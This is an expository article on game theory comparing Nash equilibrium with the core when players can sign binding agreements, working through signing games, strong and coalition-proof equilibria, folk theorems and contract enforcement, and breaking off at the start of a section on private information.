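# The core versus Nash equilibrium when many players can sign binding agreements

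## Nash equilibrium, binding agreements and the core

Nash equilibrium and the core are two standard definitions of a stable outcome in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members by signing a contract among themselves. Nash equilibrium belongs to non-cooperative game theory, where an agreement lasts only if each party wants to keep it. The core belongs to cooperative game theory, where a court or some other authority enforces agreements. The two definitions can give different outcomes for the same players and the same money, and game theorists still argue about which one to use when many players can sign enforceable contracts.

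### Strategies, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

The usual description of a game starts with a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to move. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the player, and for most of what follows it can be money.

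Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a combination of strategies an equilibrium point if every player's strategy is the best available reply to the strategies of the others. Write pᵢ(s) for player i's payoff when the players use the combination s. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy r open to i,

pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s with i switching to r).

Everybody else's strategy stays fixed while i considers the switch. Nash also let players randomise, as a poker player does by bluffing some of the time, and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies then has at least one equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest a quick test for an equilibrium: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would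 want to reconsider.

A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which Holt and Roth trace to an experiment by the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1, although both would earn 3 if they cooperated.

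### What a binding agreement changes

A binding agreement is a contract that its members cannot break once they have signed, because some authority enforces it. If the two players above sign a contract to cooperate and a court enforces it, neither can take the payoff of 5, and both get 3.

Holt and Roth point out that a Nash equilibrium can also be read as a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because doing so is in its interest as long as the others keep it too. A binding agreement need not be self-enforcing. Its signatories can commit themselves to something that each of them would later like to get out of, which is largely why people sign contracts.

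Nash's equilibrium theory assumed that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players can talk and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". He thought his theory could still cover contracts, because an analyst can treat the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game and look for the equilibria of that game. Game theorists now call this approach the Nash program. However, a game of contract signing can have a great many equilibria.

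### From strategies to coalition values

The cooperative approach drops the strategies. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, and the grand coalition is all of them. Three players can form seven coalitions, counting each player alone, and ten players can form 1,023. The analyst assigns each coalition S a coalition value, v(S), which is the total payoff that S can secure by its own agreement. The list of all coalition values is the characteristic function.

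In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player acting alone can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1. Together the players can reach a total of 6, so v({1,2}) = 6. This description replaces the game's eight payoffs with three numbers. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) argues that this loss of detail is acceptable because non-cooperative predictions can be very sensitive to the exact rules of interaction, while a more abstract description allows conclusions that do not depend on them. However, the standard description leaves out externalities, which are the effects of one coalition's actions on the payoffs of players outside it. When these effects are large, finding v(S) is itself a problem.

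Using a single number per coalition also requires transferable utility, the assumption that a coalition can divide its value among its members in any way. Money makes this possible if every player values an extra unit of it equally, however much that player already has. In his memoir *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik (1992) recalls that economists in the 1950s thought the assumption so damaging that it made cooperative theory almost useless to them. The theory's inventors had adopted the assumption to keep the calculations manageable. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive, and Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, later showed how to define the core without it, by giving each coalition a set of attainable payoff lists instead of a single number. Blocking works the same way in both versions, but the arithmetic is much easier with transferable utility.

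### Imputations, blocking and the core

Suppose the grand coalition has v(N) to share, where N stands for the set of all players. A division is a list x = (x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) of what each player receives. Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive under x. An imputation is a division that shares out exactly v(N) and gives each player at least what that player gets alone:

x(N) = v(N), and xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i.

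A coalition S blocks an outcome if it can secure more for every member through its own agreement. With transferable utility, S can do this exactly when v(S), the total it can secure, exceeds x(S), the total its members now receive. If v(S) is larger, the members can split the surplus equally and all gain. Otherwise, no split of v(S) can raise everyone's share. Only the members of S have to consent, however much the other players lose.

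The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. In inequalities, x is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The second condition covers coalitions of every size. For single players, it is the same requirement as in the definition of an imputation, so every core outcome is an imputation.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a court and money transfers, the core contains every division of 6 that gives each player at least 1, including (3, 3) and (5, 1). The Nash equilibrium payoffs (1, 1) are not in the core, because the two players can jointly block them.

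Focusing on how the grand coalition divides its value makes sense if two separate groups can always secure at least as much together as apart, a condition called superadditivity. This is often reasonable, since a merged group can usually carry on as the two groups did before. But Ray warns in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that it can fail, for instance in models where people of differing ability match up to produce something.

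### The twelve-unit example

Suppose three players each earn 0 alone, any pair earns a, and all three together earn 12. For example, three firms could run a joint project worth 12, or any two of them could run a smaller version worth a. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, worked through games of this form, with 3 to share and pairs worth 3, 0, 2 or 1. Multiplying their numbers by four gives the example here, with a equal to 12, 0, 8 or 4.

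Take a = 6. A core division has to satisfy

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 12
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 6, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 6
- x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0

Players 1 and 2 must receive at least 6 between them, and the total is 12, so player 3 can receive at most 6. The same argument applies to the other two players. So the core at a = 6 consists of all divisions of 12 in which nobody receives more than 6 and nobody receives less than 0. Here are two candidate divisions, checked against every coalition:

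| Coalition | Value | Total under (4, 4, 4) | Total under (8, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| {2} | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| {1,3} | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| {2,3} | 6 | 8 | **4** |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Under (4, 4, 4), every coalition receives at least its value, so the division is in the core. Under (8, 2, 2), players 2 and 3 receive 4 between them but could sign a contract worth 6. Splitting that equally would give them 3 each instead of 2, so they block the division.

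The outcome (0, 3, 3) wastes half of the available 12, and the grand coalition can block it in turn, so the three players need not end up there. The contract between players 2 and 3 matters mainly as an alternative that player 1 has to match. The division (6, 3, 3) matches it. Players 2 and 3 get exactly what they could get by leaving, player 1 keeps 6, and no coalition can do better for all its members.

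An allocation in the core need not be fair. At a = 6 the core includes (6, 6, 0), where player 3 gets nothing. Player 3 would join either of the others in a pair worth 6, but players 1 and 2 already have 6 each, so neither has a reason to accept. The imputations of the twelve-unit example form a triangle with corners at (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12). The core at a = 6 is a smaller triangle inside it, with corners at (6, 6, 0), (6, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 6) and a quarter of the area.

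For other values of a, the same reasoning caps each player at 12 − a. Raising a makes pairs stronger, which lowers the cap and shrinks the core, until no division of 12 fits under the cap and the core is empty. Shapley and Shubik suggested a rough general rule that the more power middle-sized groups have, the narrower the range of outcomes.

### Where the two ideas came from

The core is the older idea, although its name is more recent. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described traders who are free to "recontract", meaning they can drop one deal for a better one without asking the party they leave behind. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he defined a settlement as a contract that its parties cannot all agree to change, and a final settlement as one that recontracting with others in the market cannot upset either. This is very nearly the modern definition of the core. Edgeworth also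 saw that two traders alone can reach many final settlements, and that competition narrows the range. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) introduced the characteristic function and a different solution, the stable set. This is a set of imputations in which none blocks another, and every imputation outside the set is blocked by one inside it.

Nash, then at Princeton, announced his equilibrium in 1950 and set out the division between cooperative and non-cooperative games in a 1951 paper. Shubik recalled von Neumann saying on a train in 1952 that he did not much like Nash's solution and that a cooperative theory "made more social sense". Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley, also mathematicians at Princeton, were studying stable sets and kept finding the set of unblocked imputations inside them. Shubik, the economics student in the group, noticed that Edgeworth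 had already had the idea. By his account, they came to see the core clearly as a separate solution sometime between 1952 and 1959. Who defined it first is disputed. Aumann credited Gillies with the first explicit definition, whereas Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that it was Shapley's, in 1955. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, quotes a later remark of Aumann's that Shapley had developed the core as an independent solution in lectures in the autumn of 1953.

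### The analyst's question

When people can sign binding agreements, an analyst has to decide which outcomes count as stable. Nash equilibrium is the natural concept to try first, if only because modern textbooks put the core near the back, a decline that Graciani's *Adding a "Non-" in Cooperative Game Theory* traces. The analyst models the signing of contracts as a game and counts its equilibria. If there are too many to be informative, the core is the obvious alternative, but the case for it depends on groups being able to meet, sign and rely on enforcement, so the analyst should check that they can. The analyst then works out what each coalition can secure and whether any division gives every coalition at least that much. If many divisions do, the analyst needs a further reason to choose among them. The analyst still has to compare the result with explicit models of bargaining, answer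 the objections of non-cooperative theorists, and test it against evidence from experiments, cartels and treaties.

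## Writing contract signing as a game and counting its Nash equilibria

Applying Nash equilibrium to binding agreements requires rules for how a contract comes into force. The simplest rules have all players sign at once. In this signing game, each player names one contract, which specifies a coalition that includes the player and a division of the coalition's value among its members. A contract takes effect only if every member of its coalition names that exact contract. A player with no contract in effect earns what they could earn alone. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) describes a bargaining model with the same matching rule, where any disagreement among a coalition's members stops it from forming.

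In the twelve-unit example, suppose players 1 and 2 name the grand coalition with the division (4, 4, 4), while player 3 names the grand coalition with (3, 3, 6). Neither contract has all three signatures, so everybody earns 0.

### One player can destroy a contract but not create one

Now suppose that all three players name the grand coalition with the same imputation x. If player 1 names something else, he ends up alone with 0, because any contract with player 2 or player 3 needs their signatures and both have named x. Since x gives him at least 0, he does not gain by switching. The same is true for players 2 and 3, so every imputation is a Nash equilibrium payoff. This includes (12, 0, 0), where players 2 and 3 get nothing but neither would gain by refusing to sign.

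Any split of the amount a between any two players is also an equilibrium payoff, as long as neither gets a negative amount. If players 1 and 2 name a contract that splits a between them and player 3 names a one-person contract, players 1 and 2 would each get 0 by leaving, and player 3 has nobody to sign with. No agreement is an equilibrium too, because when each player names a one-person contract, nobody can bring a larger one into force alone.

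These are all the equilibria in which no player randomises. There are infinitely many because money is divisible, but we can count the payoff lists made up of whole units. Three players can divide 12 units in 91 such ways. At a = 6, the pair contracts add 18 more lists, such as (2, 4, 0), and the outcome with no agreement adds one, for a total of 110.

The same 91 imputations are equilibrium payoffs whether a, the amount a pair can earn, is 0 or 11, although the difference would matter a great deal to real negotiators. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a player who changes alone can never obtain the a that a pair could earn.

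More detailed rules can shrink the set of equilibria. Slikker and van den Nouweland (1997), in *A One-Stage Model of Link Formation and Payoff Division*, studied a game in which players form links in pairs and each player claims an amount of money for every link. Players who are connected, directly or through others, can earn their joint value if their claims total no more than that value. In their main example, each pair is worth 30 and all three players together are worth 72, which is the twelve-unit example at a = 5 multiplied by six. They found Nash equilibria with no links, with one link (paying, for instance, 10, 20 and 0), and with two links (paying 24 each). The network with all three links was not an equilibrium, because a player can drop one link, stay connected through the other, and take what the dropped partner was claiming for that link.

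For three players, Slikker and van den Nouweland proved that an imputation is a Nash equilibrium payoff of this game exactly when at least two of the three pairs receive their value or more, provided that the grand coalition is worth more than any pair. At a = 6 every imputation qualifies, because two players cannot both take more than 6 out of 12. At a = 9 at least two players must receive 3 or less, so (6, 3, 3) is an equilibrium payoff but (4, 4, 4) is not. This rather odd selection comes from the rules about links.

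### Letting groups change their contracts together

A strong equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The players outside the group keep their strategies fixed, as in Nash's definition. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959. A single player counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

In the signing game, the strong equilibrium payoffs are exactly the core. To see that every division x in the core is a strong equilibrium payoff, suppose that everybody names x and some group then changes its contracts so that all its members gain. A player left alone gets 0, which is no more than x gives, so each member must belong to a new contract that has taken effect. The outsiders still name x, so only members of the group can have signed a new contract. The signatories of such a contract share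 their own coalition's value, and each gets more than x gave them. Their coalition therefore blocks x, which contradicts x being in the core.

Conversely, if some coalition can block an outcome, its members can all name a contract that pays each of them more, and that contract takes effect whatever the outsiders name. So the outcome is not a strong equilibrium. The whole argument works for any number of players, as long as separate groups can never earn more in total than the grand coalition.

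Here are the numbers of whole-unit payoffs in the twelve-unit example for several values of a.

| Value of a pair, a | Nash equilibrium payoffs | Strong equilibrium payoffs (the core) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 91 |
| 4 | 104 | 61 |
| 6 | 110 | 28 |
| 8 | 116 | 1 |
| 9 | 119 | 0 |

Increasing a, the amount a pair can earn, adds Nash equilibria because there are more ways to split a larger amount, but it removes strong equilibria because the core shrinks. At a = 8, the core contains only (4, 4, 4).

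At a = 9 there is no strong equilibrium, because some group always has a better contract to sign. The cap of 12 − a is then 3 per player, so the three payoffs can total at most 9 of the 12 units. If the players start from (4, 4, 4), players 1 and 2 can sign a contract worth 9 and take 4.5 each, which leaves player 3 with 0. Player 3 can then offer player 1 a contract that pays 5 to player 1 and 4 to player 3. That leaves player 2 with 0, and player 2 can offer player 3 a contract that pays 5 to player 3 and 4 to player 2.

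Kalai, Postlewaite and Roberts (1979), in *A group incentive compatible mechanism yielding core allocations*, obtained the general version of this result for economies with public goods (goods such as street lighting that everybody enjoys once somebody has paid for them). They designed a game of exchange whose strong equilibria yield core allocations. Platt notes that its Nash equilibria guarantee only that each person does at least as well as they would alone. Slikker and van den Nouweland report a similar theorem from Borm and Tijs (1992) for a game in which each player chooses a coalition to join and claims an amount for joining it. The strong equilibria of that game correspond to the strong core, the set of outcomes where no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. With transferable utility, the strong core and the core are the same, because a coalition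 can share any gain among all its members.

Economists and computer scientists have found the same gap between Nash and strong equilibria in cost-sharing games. In *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010), players divide the cost of shared facilities or networks, and the strong equilibria are again connected to the core. The worst Nash equilibrium can cost more than the cheapest solution by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players, while every strong equilibrium achieves the lowest possible cost.

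However, strong equilibrium does not produce the core under all rules. In the link game, Slikker and van den Nouweland found that strong equilibria often leave at least one player with nothing. Suppose player 1 is linked to players 2 and 3, who are not linked to each other, and claims money on both links. Players 2 and 3 can form a link of their own while player 2 drops the link with player 1. All three are still connected, and players 2 and 3 can split whatever player 1 claimed on the dropped link. They gain whenever that claim is positive, so the player in the middle gets 0 in a strong equilibrium. The core at a = 5 includes (4, 4, 4), but no strong equilibrium of the link game gives these payoffs.

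### The same pattern in repeated games

Game theorists have found similarly large numbers of Nash equilibria in many other games where players can make their behaviour depend on what others do. They call such results folk theorems because the original one was widely known in the field before anybody published it.

The original folk theorem is about repeated games. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin 1992) gives the standard version, in which the same players play the same game forever, see all past moves, and care about their average payoff. The Nash equilibrium payoffs are all the averages that the players can jointly produce and that give each player at least the minimax level, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In the proof, everybody follows an agreed sequence of moves, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax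 level from then on. Departing doesn't help because a gain in a single round has no effect on an infinite average, whereas the punishment does.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), the minimax level is 1. Repeating the game makes (3, 3) an equilibrium payoff, but also (2, 2), (1, 1) and even (4⅓, 1). Players get the last one if player 1 defects against a cooperating player 2 in two-thirds of the rounds and both cooperate in the rest. Sorin points out that an agreement to cooperate only in prime-numbered rounds would also be an equilibrium. If the prisoner's dilemma has a known final round, however, both players get only 1 per round in equilibrium, no matter how many rounds they play.

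Aumann's 1959 theorem covers the case where groups can depart from the plan together. The strong equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game coincide with the beta-core of the original game. This is a version of the core in which a coalition blocks an outcome if, whatever the outsiders do, its members have a reply that gives them all more. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the efficient payoffs remain, running from (4⅓, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 4⅓). The payoff (2, 2) is excluded because the two players can switch to permanent cooperation.

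Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, explained the idea as a steady state. If a group could improve its position and the others could not prevent it, the players would tend to move away from the outcome over many plays. He also noted that some games have no such steady state, as in the twelve-unit example at a = 9.

### Commitments, programs and alternating offers

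A folk theorem can hold without repetition if players can commit in advance. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games played once, in which each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf and each program can read the others' code. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect and the deviator would get at most 1. Tennenholtz extended the construction to any number of players. The shared program contains an agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, a punishment for the others to carry out. Any payoffs players can reach by randomising independently are equilibrium payoffs, provided each player gets at least their minimax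 level.

These equilibria are fragile in that a program triggers the punishment if it differs by a single character, even if it behaves identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call them "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing it, so that two programs with the same behaviour get the same response.

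Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a more complete result for two players who can choose among conditional commitments. One of their examples is a divorce in which each side hires a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only when facing another flexible lawyer, and a tough one is always aggressive. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both sides to hire flexible lawyers. In general, the commitments can support in equilibrium every payoff pair that the players could reach with a jointly chosen lottery and that gives each of them at least their minimax payoff. Each player can also choose not to commit. The same technique works for more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate.

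Kalai, Kalai and colleagues also describe ordinary contracts in a way that is close to the signing game. A buyer and a seller sit in an estate agent's office with a large stock of possible contracts, and a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If there are gains from trade, there are many equilibrium contracts. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the buyer and seller would pick the same one without talking, but think it fairly likely if the two can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

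Adding haggling to these games, with players taking turns to make offers, narrows the set of equilibria when there are two players but helps much less when there are three. Suppose three players must agree unanimously on how to share 12 units. They take turns to propose, each refusal delays agreement by a round, and a unit received one round later is worth only d now. Avner Shaked and Maria Herrero showed in the 1980s that if d is at least one half, any division of the 12 units can be an equilibrium outcome. This holds even for subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards.

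Suppose the players expect to agree on (12, 0, 0), and player 2 proposes something else. Players 1 and 3 would share at most 12, so at least one of them would get 6 or less. Everybody now expects that if this player refuses, they will get all 12 in the next round. Refusing is worth 12d, which is at least 6, so the player refuses and player 2 gets nothing. The players treat any departure from the new plan in the same way, so the threat is credible. The same argument works for any other division.

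In this game the core also contains every imputation, because no pair can sign a contract without the third player. The example shows that bargaining does not narrow the outcomes, but it gives no reason to prefer the core to Nash equilibrium. Moldovanu (1992) notes in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* that folk-theorem results also appear in bargaining models where smaller coalitions can sign, unless the analyst restricts the players to stationary strategies, which ignore past offers.

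### Counting only the group deviations that would hold

Strong equilibrium also has a weakness, because it requires an agreement to withstand every joint deviation, even one that the deviating players would not stick to. For example, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma without contracts has no strong equilibrium, because the two players could gain by moving together from defection to cooperation, even though each would then prefer to defect. Moreno and Wooders (1996) criticise strong equilibrium for this reason.

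Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker requirement for players who can talk freely but "cannot make binding commitments". They defined it for small groups first, then for larger ones.

- With one player, a coalition-proof equilibrium is simply that player's best choice.
- With more players, call a choice of strategies self-enforcing if, for every smaller group, that group's strategies form a coalition-proof equilibrium of the game that remains when everybody else's strategies stay fixed.
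- A coalition-proof equilibrium is then a self-enforcing choice of strategies such that no other self-enforcing choice gives every player more.

Both players defecting in the prisoner's dilemma passes. Cooperation would pay both of them more, but it is not self-enforcing.

When contracts bind, the difference between the two concepts can disappear. In the signing game at a = 6, players 2 and 3 block the division (8, 2, 2) by signing for 3 each. If either of them then leaves, the contract collapses and the one who leaves gets 0, so the deviation is self-enforcing. The same is true of any pair that blocks an outcome in the three-player game. Coalition-proof equilibrium therefore gives the core again, and at a = 9 no such equilibrium exists. *Core implementation in modified strong and coalition proof Nash equilibria* (1992) contains a related result for the game of Borm and Tijs, where coalition-proof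 equilibria also yield the strong core.

Under different rules, coalition-proofness can select an outcome even when the core is empty. Moldovanu analysed three-player bargaining in which one player proposes a coalition and a division, the members respond in turn, and anyone who refuses makes the next proposal. He considered only stationary strategies. If the core is not empty and utility is transferable, the players reach a core division, apart from cases of indifference. If the core is empty, two players sign a contract and the third gets nothing. In the twelve-unit example at a = 9, the two who sign get 4.5 each.

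Player 3, left out of such a pair, would accept 4 from player 1, who would keep 5. Both would gain, so this deviation would count against a strong equilibrium. However, once player 1 makes the offer, player 3 can refuse it, become the next proposer, and sign with player 2 for 4.5. Player 3's promise to accept 4 is therefore not self-enforcing, whereas the signing game has no next round in which player 3 could break it.

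### What the multiplicity proves

No player can improve on a Nash equilibrium of the signing game by acting alone. From this condition, we can predict little more than that nobody will accept less than they would get alone, which is already part of the definition of an imputation. The condition also doesn't rule out the outcome with no agreement, even when 12 units are available and everybody is free to talk.

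The best reason to go beyond Nash equilibrium here is probably that players can talk to each other. If they coordinate on one contract out of many, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues expect, they must have some way to discuss it. It would be strange to assume that three people can reach (12, 0, 0) by talking but that players 2 and 3 cannot discuss signing something better. An analyst who uses communication to explain how the grand coalition reaches agreement should usually allow smaller groups to communicate too.

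This argument supports considering group deviations, but not the core in particular. Strong equilibrium and the core match in the signing game almost by construction, because a group can deviate profitably only by signing a contract among its own members that pays them all more, which is what blocking means. Anyone who doubts that groups can meet and sign while outsiders do nothing will doubt both concepts equally. In the link game, however, the same kind of group deviation pushes players towards different payoffs. An analyst could also accept Nash equilibrium and reduce the number of outcomes in another way, such as modelling the bargaining in more detail or restricting the strategies. At a = 9, the core gives no prediction, while Moldovanu's bargaining model still does.

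## Checking that the argument from binding agreements applies

In the signing game, group deviations led to the core because the rules let any group write a contract and made every fully signed contract take effect. Real negotiations may not work like that. An analyst who wants to use the core should therefore check the argument for it one premise at a time:

1. A court enforces signed agreements, so temptations that arise after signing do not matter.
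2. Any group of players may sign an agreement among themselves at no cost.
3. A group that can do better for all its members will do so, and outsiders cannot stop it.
4. Everyone knows the coalition values.
5. Therefore only core outcomes last.

The premises imply that an outcome outside the core will not last. If the players are about to settle on one, then by definition some coalition could secure more for all its members. Those members know this, and they want to sign a contract of their own. They are free to do so, and the court will hold each of them to it, so they sign.

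### The agreement phase and the action phase

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1.

As in the earlier version of this game, mutual cooperation is in the core but is not a Nash equilibrium. Each player is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 4, so no coalition can block (2, 2). But either player would gain 1 by defecting.

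The two concepts disagree because they allow players to depart at different times. Players talk and sign in an agreement phase, then do what they signed up to do in an action phase. An agreement is in the core if no group can improve on it by publicly leaving the agreement phase and making its own arrangements. Because agreements are binding, nobody can depart in the action phase. Nash equilibrium, applied to the original game, concerns only the action phase, where one player changes course while the others carry on as planned.

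Player 1 gets 3 only if player 2 is committed to cooperating while player 1 is still free to defect. Player 2 has no reason to sign such a contract. If player 1 walks out of the talks, player 2 sees this, is not bound either, and defects. Player 1 then gets 0, so the payoff of 3 is not a reason to walk out.

Aumann argued in 1961 that both concepts are cases of one general idea. An analyst chooses a set of outcomes and says when one outcome "dominates" another, meaning that somebody has both the wish and the ability to move to it. The core, in this general sense, is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Different choices give different concepts:

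| Concept | What counts as an outcome | When one outcome dominates another |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | A choice of strategies | They differ in one player's strategy, and that player prefers the new outcome |
| Strong equilibrium | A choice of strategies | They differ only in the strategies of one group, and all its members prefer the new outcome |
| The usual core | A list of payoffs | All members of some coalition prefer the new outcome, and the coalition can achieve its part of it |
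| Pareto optimality | A list of payoffs | Every player prefers the new outcome |

If Aumann is right, the choice between Nash equilibrium and the core depends mostly on which departures are possible. The analyst can often find that out by checking the laws and who can talk to whom.

### Who enforces the contract

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) again relies on "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments", who must also hold players to the threats they make while bargaining. The core requires less enforcement, because a coalition that leaves needs only its own contract to be enforced.

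This need for an umpire is a common reason to prefer Nash equilibrium, which players keep to without outside help. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, replies that non-cooperative theory relies on enforcement too. When two prisoners both defect, for example, somebody has to carry out the specific outcome that follows. More generally, he argues, standard economics presumes a legal system that protects property and upholds contracts. He also thinks enforcement lies outside cooperative theory, which specifies payoffs but not how anybody would impose them.

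His reply shows that non-cooperative theory needs an umpire too, but the core needs a more powerful one. The umpire in non-cooperative theory has to deliver the consequences of the players' moves, while the core's umpire must also carry out any contract a group has written, even when a signatory has changed their mind. Even if enforcement belongs to another part of the theory, an analyst still has to find out whether a court would uphold the contract.

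The court doesn't need unlimited power, however. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so a fine of slightly more than 1 is enough to make the contract hold. The court does need to find out who defected. If it can't, no contract can make a fine depend on defection, and both players defect whatever they have signed. The pair is then worth 0 instead of 4, and the only core outcome is (0, 0), which is also the Nash equilibrium payoff. (Repeated play can sometimes take the place of a court, as the folk theorems showed.)

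Being able to enforce an agreement also doesn't guarantee that every player will sign it. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, distinguish enforcing an agreement from forming it, using the example of a cartel. Once several firms have agreed to charge the monopoly price, each is tempted to undercut the others, and an enforceable contract removes that temptation. But while the firms are still negotiating, one of them may decide to stay out and let the others form a smaller cartel. A court can't prevent this, because that firm hasn't signed a contract.

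### Who can sign with whom

A core outcome always uses the whole value of the grand coalition, so if the available kinds of contract lead to waste, the outcome is not in the core. This gives a simple test of whether players are free enough to sign agreements.

Binding promises can fail this test when each player makes them separately. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let players promise payments that depend on what everyone later does. All players know the game and promising costs nothing, but the promises are one-sided, so nobody signs a joint plan.

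To see how this can go wrong, suppose the lone defector's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 4 instead of 3 and each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. Neither then gains by defecting, the payments cancel out, and both end up with 2.

However, player 1 can do better with a different promise. He promises to return anything player 2 pays him and to pay player 2 an extra 1.10 if player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects. Player 1 will now defect. Player 2 expects this and cooperates, because player 2 gets 0.10 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Player 1 gets 4 − 1.10 = 2.90, which is more than 2.

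Player 2 could do the same. Each player can therefore secure almost 3, whatever the other promises, but mutual cooperation produces only 4 in total, so it can't be an equilibrium of the promising game. A jointly signed contract would have achieved it. With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie found that efficient outcomes can be equilibria, but so can any of the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

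Even where joint contracts are available, some groups may be unable to meet. In *Contractual Chains*, Watson (2024) studied players who can sign contracts only in pairs, and only with partners they are linked to. In one of his examples, two technology firms each have their own supplier. If neither supplier makes specialised parts, each supplier gets 4 and each firm gets 2. If both do, each supplier gets 2 and each firm gets 6, which raises the total from 12 to 16. If all four could sign one contract, each firm could pay its supplier 3 and everybody would gain 1.

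Suppose instead that each firm can sign only with its own supplier. If the other supplier makes the parts, a firm and its supplier together earn 8 if their supplier also makes them and 9 if it doesn't. If the other supplier doesn't make the parts, the pair earns 2 if their supplier does and 6 if it doesn't. Neither pair wants a contract to make the parts, so the total stays at 12, whatever procedure the pairs use for signing. The grand coalition could block this outcome if all its members could sign an agreement together.

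Watson then lets the two firms sign with each other as well, so that the four players form a chain. He also gives each supplier a third option, which earns it 9 if the other supplier makes the parts. Suppose each linked pair exchanges offers privately in one round and accepts or declines them in a second. Supplier 1 could decline everything in the second round and take the third option. Supplier 4 wouldn't know and would still make the parts, so supplier 1 would get 9. In any efficient equilibrium, each supplier would therefore have to get at least 9, and each firm at least the 2 it can get by signing nothing. These add up to 22, but only 16 is available, so no equilibrium is efficient. Supplier 1 gains by leaving only because nobody else finds out in time, whereas the argument for the core assumes that players leave publicly.

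Watson proved that a better signing procedure fixes this. For players connected through some chain of links, the procedure has an efficient equilibrium, whatever the payoffs are. With four players, it has four rounds in which linked pairs can agree on contracts, followed by two rounds in which either party can cancel for a penalty. Each player also guarantees to each partner that the players further along the chain will do their part. If a player pulls out, their partner faces large penalties under those guarantees, so the partner cancels too. The cancellations spread, and the players probably end up back at the inefficient equilibrium they started from, so nobody wants to pull out.

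Watson suggests using the theorem as a reference point, since real players may lack the right procedure or may settle on a bad equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the court can see everyone's actions. If the court sees only some of what happened, then in some cases with three or more players, suitable contracts exist but no procedure leads to an efficient outcome in equilibrium.

Ordinary costs can also keep a coalition from forming. Twenty firms can form 1,048,575 coalitions, and most of these will never meet. In the twelve-unit example at a = 9, suppose that a pair has to pay a lawyer 1 unit to draw up its contract, while the grand coalition already has a contract ready to sign. The pair is then worth 8, and (4, 4, 4) is in the core, which was empty before. An analyst who ignores signing costs and missing links will rule out outcomes that no coalition would actually block.

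### Private information

A coalition can hardly compare an offer with its own value if its members don't know that value. Private information can also reduce that value, because a contract may have to depend on something only one member knows, and that member may lie about it.

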